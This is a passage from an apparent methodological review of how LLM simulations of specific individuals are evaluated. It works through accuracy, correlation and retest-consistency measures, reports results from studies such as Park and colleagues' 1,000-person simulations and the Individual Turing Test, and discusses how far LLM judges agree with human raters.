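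Under these scores, a stronger trait is better and variation between replies is a fault, which is a different goal from the one Fleeson's work suggests. IRIS adapts its method to the situation so that the personality comes out strongly in every situation, but Ruth's extraversion should come out at 3.5 with her sister and 1.5 at work. A developer could instead sort her messages by recipient, estimate her level in each setting, and steer the model towards that level. Wei and colleagues tested high and low levels of generic traits, so their work doesn't show how well this would reproduce a real person.

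### Consistent, but with what?

Most of these methods check a simulation against a written description. As with Bai and colleagues' tests, that description can be wrong about Ruth, and training for consistency would then make the simulation repeat the error more consistently.

*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) shows that checking only whether a model repeats its answers can make an inaccurate simulation look excellent. Models played patients from published cases and filled in a standard questionnaire on eating-disorder symptoms 50 times in separate conversations. For five of the six models, the scores typically varied by only 2–4% of their average, and 30% of the items got the same answer every time. Yet the scores were higher than the published ones for the same cases, and in four of five models they rose further during nine exchanges of neutral conversation.

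## Scoring a simulation against the person's own answers

A developer can test whether a simulation of Ruth is accurate by asking Ruth and the simulation the same questions and comparing their answers. The result depends heavily on how the developer scores the comparison.

### Accuracy, correlation and retest consistency

Suppose five people rate the statement "I would move to another city for a better-paid job" from 1 (never) to 5 (certainly), and two models predict their answers. One model predicts 4 for everybody. The other ranks the people correctly but predicts one point too low for each.

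| | Ruth | Ana | Tom | Lena | Marek | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Same guess for all | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | none |
| One point too low | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 1 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error, as a share of the largest possible error. With $t_i$ for person $i$'s true answer, $g_i$ for the guess and $n$ for the number of people,

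$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|g_i - t_i|}{5 - 1}.$$

The constant guess is wrong by 2, 1, 0, 0 and 1 points, an average of 0.8, so its accuracy is 0.80. The low guesses are each wrong by one point, so their accuracy is 0.75.

Correlation across people measures whether higher guesses go with higher answers:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)(t_i - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}},$$

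where $\bar g$ and $\bar t$ are the averages. The low guesses have a perfect correlation of 1, although not one of them is right. The constant guess has no correlation at all, because it doesn't vary and the formula would divide by zero.

So the model that can't tell Ruth from Marek is more accurate, but the other model is far more useful for finding out who would move, and a developer who noticed its error could fix it by adding a point. Counting only exact matches, as many survey comparisons do, widens the constant guess's lead to 40% against 0%. The Aligned Score that Zhu and colleagues used for PAPI is an average error, so it can also favour a constant guess.

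People also change their answers from week to week, so researchers often divide a model's accuracy by retest consistency to avoid penalizing it for missing answers that the person wouldn't repeat. Suppose Tom answers 5 when asked again two weeks later, and the other four people repeat their answers. The second round predicts the first with an accuracy of 0.95, and dividing by that raises the two models' scores to 0.84 and 0.79, which are still lower than the constant guess's score.

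The ratio can also exceed 1. Suppose Ruth would answer "yes" to a question on 80% of days and "no" on the rest. Two of her answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a model that always answers "yes" matches her answer 80% of the time, so the ratio is 0.80/0.68 ≈ 1.18.

### What the 85% is a fraction of

The best-known result in this field is a ratio of this kind, from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans for a two-hour spoken interview with an AI interviewer. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, took a 44-item Big Five test, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole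 interview transcript in GPT-4o's prompt.

The simulations chose the participant's exact answer to 68.85% of the survey questions, while the participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the well-known score of 85%, but the simulations got nearly a third of the answers wrong. On the same scale, simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%, and those given a paragraph the participants had written about themselves scored 70%.

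The paper has changed its title twice. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) cites it as "LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals", which is the title of a later version, not a separate study. For the newest version, from November 2026, Park and colleagues reran everything with Claude Opus 5.5, dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated something in the interview, and tested simulations built from the participants' other survey answers. The table shows the percentage of exact matches on the remaining 150 questions, with the average ratio to retest consistency for the newer model.

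| Information about the person | GPT-4o (%) | Opus 5.5 (%) | Ratio, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2 | 60.4 | 0.77 |
| Own short description | 56.2 | 59.7 | 0.76 |
| Other survey answers | 64.9 | 69.3 | 0.88 |
| Interview | 65.6 | 69.4 | 0.88 |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3 | 72.8 | 0.92 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5 | 79.5 | |

GPT-4o's score with the interview fell from 68.85% to 65.6%, probably because it could look up answers to some of the dropped questions. With either model, using the interview still scored about nine points higher than using demographics. This is also better evidence that rich profiles help than the disputed studies of invented personas, because it compares each simulation with a real person.

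The ratios flatter the simulations, though, because even a very crude method gets a high one. On 132 of the questions, Park and colleagues tried giving every participant the sample's most common answer. This was right 57.2% of the time, which is already 73% of the participants' own consistency of 78.8%. A fairer scale starts at that baseline:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{a_{\text{model}} - a_{\text{common}}}{a_{\text{retest}} - a_{\text{common}}}.$$

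With the interview, Opus 5.5 got 68.2% of these questions right, which closed 51% of the gap between treating everyone alike and matching people as well as they match themselves. It closed 68% of the gap with the interview and survey answers together, and only 6% with demographics alone.

A conventional statistical classifier did as well as the best of these simulations. Given a participant's demographics and other survey answers, it was right 72.6% of the time after training on about 840 other participants' answers to the question it was predicting, and 69.8% of the time after training on only 200. A language model needs no such answers, so its advantage is on questions that nobody has asked before.

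### Personality scores and games

For the Big Five, Park and colleagues mainly report a different correlation, computed between each person's five trait scores and the simulation's five, then averaged over people. The interview simulations reached 0.83 with Opus 5.5, and people's own retests reached 0.95. A simulation can score well on this measure by matching what people in general are like. Most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so the same average profile could correlate well with both Ruth's and Marek's scores. Simulations given only demographics reached 0.73.

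Correlation across people is a harder test, because the simulation has to reproduce differences between people, such as who is more extraverted. The interview simulations had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the retest.

The difference is even larger in the games. In one game, a player divides money with a stranger. In another, each player decides how much to put into a shared pool. Within a person, the interview simulations' choices correlated with the real ones at 0.48, mostly because a model can learn which games tend to draw larger amounts. Across people, the correlation was only 0.11, compared with 0.44 when people played the games again themselves. No prompted simulation came closer to people's choices, on average, than predicting the sample's mean for each game. Adding interviews or survey answers to the demographics did not reduce the error.

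Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, the startup whose twins CVS used. They collected the data and finished the first analysis before founding the company, but made the later revisions after.

### The same people, new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how well twins answer questions unlike those in the person's record. They used Twin-2K-500. Its twins had done well at predicting answers held back from the original survey, with 72% accuracy, or 88% of people's retest consistency.

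The researchers invited the original participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each participant, using one of three prompts. The full prompt contained the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. The second contained 14 demographic facts about the person, and the third contained no information about them.

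| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the full record and demographics alone could easily be due to chance. Random answers score 0.629, and the model scored 0.105 higher than that without any information about the person. Giving it all 500 answers raised the score by only another 0.014.

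The full record helped more with telling people apart. Its correlation of 0.197 was clearly better than the 0.145 for demographics, but it still means that the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% of the variation in people's answers. (The correlation of 0.080 without personal data arises because some participants saw different versions of a question, so the model's answers varied too.)

One outcome, a rating of how little control people felt they had, behaved much like the example with five people. Replacing demographics with the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins became better at identifying who felt less in control than others, but barely better at predicting how strongly each person felt it.

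Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, but changing the model didn't help much. The highest correlation of any set-up was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers set to zero. A summary a tenth as long as the full record did about as well. Newer models have since come out and might do better.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the twins' errors and found five.

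1. Insufficient individuation means that the twins resemble one another too much. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed from the answers of a model without personal data by 0.175 on average, and from the real person's answers by 0.252.
2. Stereotyping means relying on a person's demographic group. Twins with the full record differed from twins with only demographics by 0.132, so 500 answers moved them surprisingly little.
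3. Representation bias means that some people get better twins than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.
4. Ideological biases push the answers in a consistent direction. The twins trusted other people more than the participants did, minded online targeting less, and were more willing to accept hiring by algorithm.
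5. Hyper-rationality means knowing and reasoning too much. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to know it when people didn't. They also failed to show some familiar human biases, such as sticking with a preselected option, when the experiment was new. In a classic published version of that experiment, the twins did show the bias, probably because the model had read about it.

The comparisons behind the first two distortions exaggerate them somewhat. Suppose Ruth answers a question with a 2 half the time and a 4 half the time. The safest prediction is 3, so two good models might both predict it, agreeing perfectly with each other but missing Ruth's answer by a point every time. For the same reason, good predictions usually vary less than real answers do. In Park and colleagues' data, the conventional classifier's predictions had 85% of the spread of people's answers, about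 the same as the simulations built from interviews and survey answers (87%). Simulations built from demographics had only 70%, so they were too uniform even allowing for this effect.

Park and colleagues repeated several of these tests with Opus 5.5. Simulations given only demographics agreed with a model given no information about the person 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time, as the first distortion would predict. Simulations given interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time, compared with 64% for the model given no information and 69% for the demographic stereotype. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups shrank from 6.9 to 2.7 points, but the gap for religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9.

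Richer records didn't reduce hyper-rationality in the games, although that may be the wrong name for the problem. In one game, people put 74% of their money into a shared pool and the simulations put in 56%, which fits hyper-rationality because a player earns more by keeping the money. In a second game, a player could send money to a stranger, who received three times the amount and could return some of it. The strangers returned almost half, so sending everything paid best, yet the simulations sent 52% and people sent 68%. Without any personal data, the model chose 50% in both games. The simulations seem to be stuck near that default, whether or not it earns them more money.

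### Answers that are too consistent

A simulation can also be more consistent than the person it imitates. When Park and colleagues ran their Opus 5.5 interview simulations twice, the simulations repeated 96% of their survey answers and 92% of their Big Five answers. The 200 people they imitated repeated 80% of their survey answers and 58% of their Big Five answers two weeks later. Consistency depends on the model, however. GPT-4o repeated 79% of its survey answers, slightly fewer than people did, and other models change their answers when the questions are reordered.

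Answers within a single questionnaire were too consistent as well. Ruth might call herself reserved and also agree that she is talkative, because she is thinking of her sister. A model that has concluded from her interview that she is an introvert will tend to answer every item accordingly. Psychologists measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which rises as the answers to items about the same trait agree more closely. For $k$ items whose answers have an average correlation of $\bar r$ with one another, it is approximately

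$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

Alpha was 0.84 for people and 0.92 for their interview simulations. With eight items per trait, that implies an average correlation between items of about 0.40 for people and 0.59 for simulations. The simulations' political views were also too consistent. Their attitudes correlated with their ideology at 0.43 on average, compared with 0.26 for people, so simulated conservatives held fewer liberal opinions than real conservatives do.

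Questionnaire manuals treat a high alpha as a strength, so a researcher who judged the simulations by alpha alone would rate them above the people they imitate. In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) argue that plausible scores are not enough, and that a simulation's answers must also vary as much as people's, with traits related to one another as they are in people. They compared GPT's answers to a short Big Five questionnaire with those of 111 Italian students, and present the results as cautionary evidence.

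### Predicting how people change their minds

Most survey questions measure what someone thinks now. A simulation of Ruth should also predict how she would respond to news, such as learning that the employer in the other city will pay for her friend's flat. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of prediction with 54 people on three policy topics: healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what may be built where).

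Participants rated their support for a policy from 1 to 10 and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5. They then gave new ratings for hypothetical changes, such as keeping camera footage for only two days. In a separate interview, a chatbot asked them 8 to 20 questions about their reasoning. Models used these data to infer a current belief, such as whether the person thinks that more reliable technology would increase support for cameras, and to predict the new ratings. A prediction counted as right if it was within two points on the ten-point scale or one point on the five-point scale, so a guess of 5 out of 10 was right for any true answer from 3 to 7.

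| Predictor | Current beliefs (%) | New ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The person, two weeks later | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Best result for each task | 77.6 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o, the person's answers on the same topic | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o, the person's answers on another topic | 58.6 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 58.5 | 39.8 |
| Most common answer | 65.8 | 58.2 |

On the new ratings, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 68.61%, while people's agreement with themselves was 85.66%. The figure for people comes from only 13 participants, with a margin of error from about 81% to 90%, but even the lower end is 12 points above the model's score. On the scale that starts from the most common answer, the best results closed 62% of the gap for current beliefs and 38% for new ratings.

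One reason is that the models tended to predict that people's opinions would stay the same. On healthcare, GPT-4o recognized whether an opinion had changed only 49% of the time, but when it did detect a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time.

Giving models more of the interview hardly helped. Li and colleagues gave them anywhere from five question-and-answer pairs to the whole interview. With the whole interview, accuracy on current beliefs rose by 5.2 points, but with so few participants this could be chance. Accuracy on the new ratings stayed within one point of its starting value, and for 43% of person-topic combinations it didn't change at any length. Many participants gave their decisive reasons early, and removing those exchanges hurt accuracy more than replacing later ones with unrelated text.

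Park and colleagues found something similar with much longer interviews. Deleting a random 80% of the transcript lowered Opus 5.5's survey accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it to 68.7%. These results, like those from the half-hour personality interviews, suggest that a short interview can give a developer most of the benefit, at least for predicting survey answers.

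### Why the three studies seem to disagree

Much of the difference between results such as an 85% success, a correlation of 0.197 and a score of 68.61% comes from the units. Park's 85% is a ratio to retest consistency. Expressed the same way, HugAgent's 68.61% becomes 80%, which is close to Park's result.

Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated correlations across questions for each person, while they calculated them across people for each question. That explains part of the difference, but the newest version of Park's study also includes correlations across people, and these are still much higher than 0.197. For survey questions with ordered answers, the interview simulations reached 0.57, and for yes-or-no questions 0.65. (These are estimates of the correlation between the opinions underlying the answers, which usually come out higher than ordinary correlations.)

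Participants' inconsistency can't account for the rest of the gap. Peng's correlation of 0.197 isn't corrected for people who would answer differently next time. Even if their answers correlated at only 0.5 with a retest, the usual correction, which divides by the square root of that number, would raise 0.197 only to 0.28. The form of the information about each person doesn't seem to matter much either, because in Park's study other survey answers worked as well as an interview.

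A better explanation is that the records differ in how much they reveal about the answers being predicted. The General Social Survey asks about people's circumstances and long-held attitudes, which also come up when they talk about their lives for two hours. The researchers estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one in ten survey questions and give a basis for inferring another four in ten. Peng's studies mostly asked people to react to something new, and a questionnaire on personality and economic preferences gives few clues about those reactions. When Park's participants had to do something new, in the games, the correlation across people was 0.11, even lower than in Peng's studies.

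HugAgent tested this most directly, by having GPT-4o predict a person's views on one topic from their answers about another. Someone's views on surveillance cameras, for example, did little to help it predict their views on zoning. Its average accuracy on current beliefs was 58.6%, practically the same as with demographics alone. Li and colleagues conclude that models match a question to related statements in the record instead of working out how the person thinks. The failure to predict people's choices in moral dilemmas from one-hour interviews fits this pattern.

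Before trusting a simulation of Ruth with her friend's request for a loan, a developer should therefore test it on questions that her record covers no better than it covers that request. For example, the developer could remove every message about money from the record and have the simulation predict her past decisions about money. A high score on questions that her record partly answers would be little evidence of how well the simulation would handle the loan request.

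## Testing whether people can tell the simulation from the person

Unlike a questionnaire, free conversation has no answer key. Ruth could respond to her friend's news in many ways, so a simulated reply can differ from her real one and still be something she might have sent.

Without an answer key, replies have to be judged in other ways. People who know Ruth can judge whether a reply sounds like her, while strangers can judge only whether it sounds like someone of her general type. Programs can compare measurable features of the texts, such as word choice. A language-model judge, or LLM judge, can rate how well a reply fits a description of Ruth.

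Friends are the best judges of identity fidelity, which is whether a reply sounds like a particular person. But Ruth has a limited number of friends, and they won't read the thousands of replies that a benchmark produces. Substitutes that are easier to use at that scale may instead measure human-likeness, which is whether a reply sounds like a human.

### Seven friends and five strangers

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave friends and strangers the same task. A volunteer contributed 72,652 private messages spanning about ten years and answered 60 prompts. Half were everyday questions, such as what news the volunteer had seen recently. The other half asked for opinions, such as whether facts or opinions matter more when reading the news.

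Five simulations, all built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, answered the same prompts. The first was fine-tuned on the messages with LoRA, the second retrieved up to five passages, and the third used A-Mem, a memory system that organizes past messages into linked notes. The fourth combined fine-tuning with retrieval, and the fifth combined fine-tuning with A-Mem.

The judges saw the real reply and the five simulated ones in random order, and ranked them by how plausible each was as the volunteer's own. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years (the researchers excluded close relatives). The other five were strangers who knew only the volunteer's work history, education and demographics.

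The strangers ranked the unmodified model with memory as more convincing than the volunteer's real replies, by a margin far too large to be chance, but the friends ranked the real replies first. Even the closest simulation, which combined memory with fine-tuning, ranked below the real replies among friends (p = 0.006), meaning that a gap this large would arise about 6 times in 1,000 if the friends couldn't tell the difference.

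The friends' advantage was smaller than the p-value of 0.006 may suggest. The researchers report both win rates and p-values for other comparisons, and these imply that the real reply won about 58% of the time here. The test also treats every comparison as independent, but the same seven friends judged replies to the same 60 prompts, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value indicates.

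### Style from fine-tuning, opinions from retrieval

The simulations that combined retrieval with fine-tuning did best with the friends. They beat fine-tuning alone in 61% of comparisons and retrieval alone in 69%. Fine-tuning alone beat retrieval alone in 61%.

Fine-tuning helped most on everyday questions, where brevity and informal phrasing matter, and retrieval and memory helped most on opinions. One prompt asked whether the volunteer preferred big cities or the slower pace of small ones. The volunteer answered flatly that big cities were better because you meet all kinds of people. The fine-tuned model's reply was suitably casual, but it described both as appealing and ended by returning the question. The reply from the model with memory leaned towards big cities but mentioned sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town. The model with both memory and fine-tuning produced a short, firm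 answer against small cities, which the judges ranked highest of the five simulated replies.

Part of the difference in style is length. Guo and colleagues report precision, the share of a simulated reply's words that also occur in the real one, and recall, the share of the real reply's words that also occur in the simulated one. Both fractions have the number of shared words as their numerator, so dividing recall by precision gives a rough estimate of the simulated replies' length relative to the real ones.

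| Simulation | Precision | Recall | Implied length (real reply = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.157 | 0.213 | 1.4 |
| Retrieval | 0.101 | 0.295 | 2.9 |
| Memory | 0.111 | 0.361 | 3.3 |
| Retrieval and fine-tuning | 0.178 | 0.171 | 1.0 |
| Memory and fine-tuning | 0.165 | 0.159 | 1.0 |

Without fine-tuning, the model wrote about three times as much as the volunteer. A friend could reject such a reply for its length alone, so telling the model to be brief might close some of the gap between retrieval and fine-tuning. The researchers interpret the higher recall as a sign that retrieval grounds replies in the person's history, but longer replies also match more of the person's actual words by chance.

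They then varied how many years of history the model with both memory and fine-tuning could use, from only the latest year to all ten. Word overlap with the real replies rose until about eight years and then fell slightly, perhaps because the oldest messages reflect habits the volunteer no longer has. No friend judged these versions, and the turning point could depend on when this volunteer's life changed.

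Testing one volunteer is enough to show that friends and strangers can reach opposite verdicts on the same replies, which refutes the assumption that a simulation that seems human must also resemble its target. But a single volunteer is too few to estimate how often this happens, or how well any method would work for Ruth, whose style may be easier or harder to copy than the volunteer's. Adding more judges wouldn't solve this problem, because they would all be judging the same person.

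Qwen2.5-7B was small even when it came out in 2024, so its failure is weak evidence that current models would fail. The ranking of methods might also change with a stronger model, which can pick up more of a person's style from retrieved examples without fine-tuning.

### Live conversations with people who know the target

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez et al., 2025) tested simulations of 12 people in live chats. The 114 judges each knew the person being simulated. They texted for three minutes with either that person or a simulation, then decided whether they had been talking to a human or an AI.

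| Conversation partner | Judged human (%) |
|---|---|
| The real person | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the full history, with memory | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the full history | 42.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5.4 |

With 12 targets, the evidence that fine-tuning works better than prompting no longer comes from a single volunteer, at least for models of that generation. The split between style and substance also reappears. Adding memory to the fully fine-tuned model raised its average human-likeness rating from 3.50 to 4.17 out of 7 on personal topics, such as a favourite holiday. On general topics, such as pineapple on pizza, the rating fell from 3.48 to 3.19, a difference that could be due to chance. The model sometimes forced a remembered detail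 into a conversation where it didn't belong.

Judges who texted with the target more often tended to do better. Closeness mattered less, and some siblings and close friends who rarely texted the target were fooled. A colleague who messages Ruth every day may therefore be a better judge than the brother who phones her at Christmas.

These judges had one partner at a time and had to choose between human and AI, so a simulation could pass by sounding like a different human being. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a game in which the judge chats with the target and an impersonator at once and has to say which is the target. The players discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbid giveaway questions about shared memories.

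Groups of three friends first played the game without an AI. The judge found the real target in 17 of 30 rounds, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Ten minutes of text on a neutral topic may not reveal enough about a person for a friend to recognize them. A simulation that fools half of the judges under these conditions has imitated the person as well as their friends can, which is easier than it sounds.

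The team then built a simulation of their lead author. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro relevant passages from an archive of 434,085 messages, the author's scores on a 120-item personality questionnaire, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Judges chose the simulation over a friend's imitation in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author over the simulation in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The second is compatible with judges choosing the author anywhere from 43% to 82% of the time, so it doesn't show whether they choose him more often than the simulation.

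Several judges explained that they had recognized the author's habits in the simulation's messages but found them overdone. The simulation overused emojis, repeated one of his greetings three times in the same format, and used a catchphrase early in the conversation that he tends to save for the end. When one judge called the simulation incompetent, it did not object, and the judge remarked that the author would have pushed back. The researchers suspect that their prompt contributed, because it instructed the model to stay on topic.

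### Text statistics that penalize exaggeration

A score that rewards a simulation for showing more of a person's habits would favour such a caricature. *EVAL4SIM* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) instead compares simulated conversations with human ones on three measures and subtracts points for deviation in either direction.

1. Adherence is how easily a search program can find the conversation that belongs to a given persona among up to 1,000 others. With human conversations the program does almost perfectly when there are few alternatives and much worse when there are many. If simulated conversations are easier to find than that, the speakers are probably announcing their traits ("As a teacher, I...").
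2. Consistency is how well a program can tell whether two texts have the same speaker, based on how often each sequence of four characters occurs.
3. Naturalness is how well each turn follows from the last, and how rarely speakers contradict their persona or themselves, according to a model trained to detect contradictions.

For consistency and naturalness, with $s_{\text{sim}}$ for the simulation's raw score and $s_{\text{human}}$ for the human one,

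$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{|s_{\text{sim}} - s_{\text{human}}|}{s_{\text{human}}}.$$

If human speakers score 0.60 for consistency, simulations scoring 0.48 and 0.72 both get a similarity of 0.8. Adherence uses a similar comparison over the whole range of group sizes.

Among ten collections of simulated conversations, the average of the three similarity scores ranged from 0.888 to 0.951. Qwen3 14B came closest to people on consistency (0.976) but ranked ninth on naturalness (0.892), a difference that a single score would have hidden. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored higher overall than the 27-billion-parameter version.

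The method is less suited to judging a simulation of Ruth because its human reference texts come from other people. Bao and colleagues used PersonaChat, in which paid participants chatted as characters described in short invented profiles. A perfect score would mean that the simulations as a group resemble those participants as a group. The consistency measure also compares a simulation's texts only with one another, not with Ruth's. A developer could adapt the method by pairing simulated messages with Ruth's real ones and checking whether the program can tell them apart no better than it can two of her own. This would test whether the simulation matches her style, but not whether it matches her opinions.

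Statistics that compare each reply with the real one have a different problem in that they hardly separate good simulations from bad ones. In the TwinVoice benchmark, Du and colleagues scored replies from seven models with BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their embeddings. The models' averages all fell between 75.8 and 76.9 out of 100. When GPT-5 judged the same models' replies against three wrong options, it preferred the model's reply 37% to 49% of the time, depending on the model.

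### Recognizing a reply and writing one

TwinVoice also tests whether a model can recognize the person's real reply among four options, where random guessing is right 25% of the time. The table compares the model's accuracy on this test with how often the GPT-5 judge preferred the model's own reply.

| Source of the conversations | Claude Sonnet 4, recognizing (%) | Claude Sonnet 4, writing (%) | GPT-5, recognizing (%) | GPT-5, writing (%) |
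|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese microblog posts | 53.9 | 37.5 | 46.9 | 38.7 |
| Telegram messages | 84.4 | 52.9 | 77.4 | 54.0 |
| Novels | 90.2 | 53.4 | 89.4 | 52.9 |

Both models were much better at recognizing a person's reply than at writing one, so a multiple-choice score overstates how well a model would simulate that person in conversation. When the judge instead rated how close the models' replies were to the real ones on a scale from 1 to 5, both models averaged only about 2.1.

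The wrong options may explain some of the differences between rows. For the microblogs they were real replies by other users, while for the novels a language model wrote them. The paper describes the wrong Telegram options once as real replies and once as GPT-5's work. If GPT-5 wrote them, a model could often find the right answer by picking the only option a human wrote, without knowing anything about the person. The microblog row would then be the only clear test of identity fidelity, and it has the lowest scores.

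People found the microblog task hard too. On a sample of 50 items, three annotators chose the right reply 64% of the time on average and 66% by majority vote, compared with 60% for GPT-5. The majority vote was right on three more items than GPT-5. The annotators were strangers who had read some of the user's posts, so their score doesn't measure how well a friend could do.

### Breaking a judgment into parts

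An LLM judge that gives one overall score tends to be too kind to a fluent reply. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, propose structured behavioural inference, in a method called PRISM. It splits the judgment into three parts: what the reply is trying to do, how it treats the other person, and how it is worded. For each part, the judge model chooses between A (fits the persona), B (unclear) and C (doesn't fit). The program ignores the choice itself and reads off the probability $q_d(A)$ that the model gives to option A, then averages over the parts:

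$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{d=1}^{3} q_d(A).$$

Suppose a simulation of Ruth asks about the notice period, fairly politely, but in Marek's lower-case style. The three probabilities might be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, for a mediocre overall score of 0.53. The developer can see from the separate probabilities that only the wording needs work.

The researchers tested PRISM on examples from BIG5-CHAT, the set of dialogues in which each reply expresses a high or low level of one trait. In the harder version, a judge has to score the right example above two similar but wrong ones, such as an extraverted reply when the persona should give an agreeable one. Strict accuracy counts a case as a success only if the right example scores higher than both, so a tie is a failure. The pairwise score counts each tie as half a success.

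| Judge | Strict accuracy (%) | Pairwise score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, one overall score | 36.5 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4, one overall score | 46.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5 with PRISM | 68.2 | 80.9 |
| Three human raters | 75.0 | 90.5 |

PRISM raises a small model's strict accuracy far above GPT-5.4's, but most of that lead comes from ties. A judge that answers with a whole number from 1 to 5 often gives two replies the same score, while PRISM's probabilities are almost never equal. When ties count as half, the lead shrinks to less than two points, though PRISM still improves on Qwen2.5 itself by about nine points. The human figures come from only 50 cases.

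The method also gave steadier results when the researchers swapped one judge model for another. Overall scores changed noticeably with the choice of model and with the switch from a five-point scale to a seven-point one. But PRISM requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Like any score based on a trait profile, it also can't distinguish Ruth from someone with the same traits.

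### When judges agree with people

Researchers usually defend an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with human raters about as well as the raters agree with each other. The common measure is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. With $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_e$ for chance agreement,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 0.6 when two raters agree on 80% of cases and chance alone would give 50%. In TwinVoice, kappa was 0.65 between the judge and people and 0.67 between people. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports values between 0.60 and 0.70 for a judge against each of three annotators, and 0.62 among the annotators. Agreement on whether a persona's style stayed consistent across turns was weak, both between the judge and people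 and among people themselves. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that a judge's ratings of Big Five traits in replies matched one human rater's exactly in 62% of cases and came within one point in 88%.

*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can work out who is speaking, a simpler skill that a judge ought to have. Models saw a line from a novel, a script or an educational video, along with the line before it and four or five possible speakers. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for human volunteers. In one case, Harry Potter is thinking about why Ron doesn't understand him, and someone replies that he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. The speaker is Ron, but a later version of Gemini gave him a 10% probability and Hermione 75%, because the reply sounded measured.

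The comparison is somewhat biased against the models. Zhou and colleagues kept only items that were difficult for another language model, and they showed the volunteers a separate sample of a third model's confident mistakes. People may find such items easy. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may have closed much of the gap. A more lasting result may be that models with extra training on role-play did worse than the versions without it.

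In all of these studies the human raters were strangers to the target or readers of fiction, so good agreement shows that an LLM judge can replace a stranger, not that it can recognize Ruth. The strangers in the Individual Turing Test preferred a simulation to the real person, and a judge that agreed with them perfectly would make the same mistake. Before relying on an LLM judge, a developer should have a few of Ruth's friends rank a sample of replies and compare the judge's rankings with theirs.

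### How a famous name raises the score

Many benchmarks avoid the shortage of private data by using fictional characters, whom models may already know. To measure how much this knowledge helps, Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, replaced the character's name with a placeholder, left the rest of the description unchanged, and restored the name before scoring. The scores below are for consistency with the character, from 1 to 5.

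| Model | With the name | Without the name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 |

Only GPT-4o's drop is statistically significant. Its score for behaving like the character fell most, from 2.839 to 2.607, which suggests that it had been filling gaps in the description from memory.

The small drops are better read as a minimum estimate of how much memory matters, because a model can often guess who the character is. The procedure hides Harry Potter's name but leaves Ron's and Hermione's in place. In one published example, the model plays Draco Malfoy without his name and has to answer a question about Potter, Gryffindor and Quidditch.

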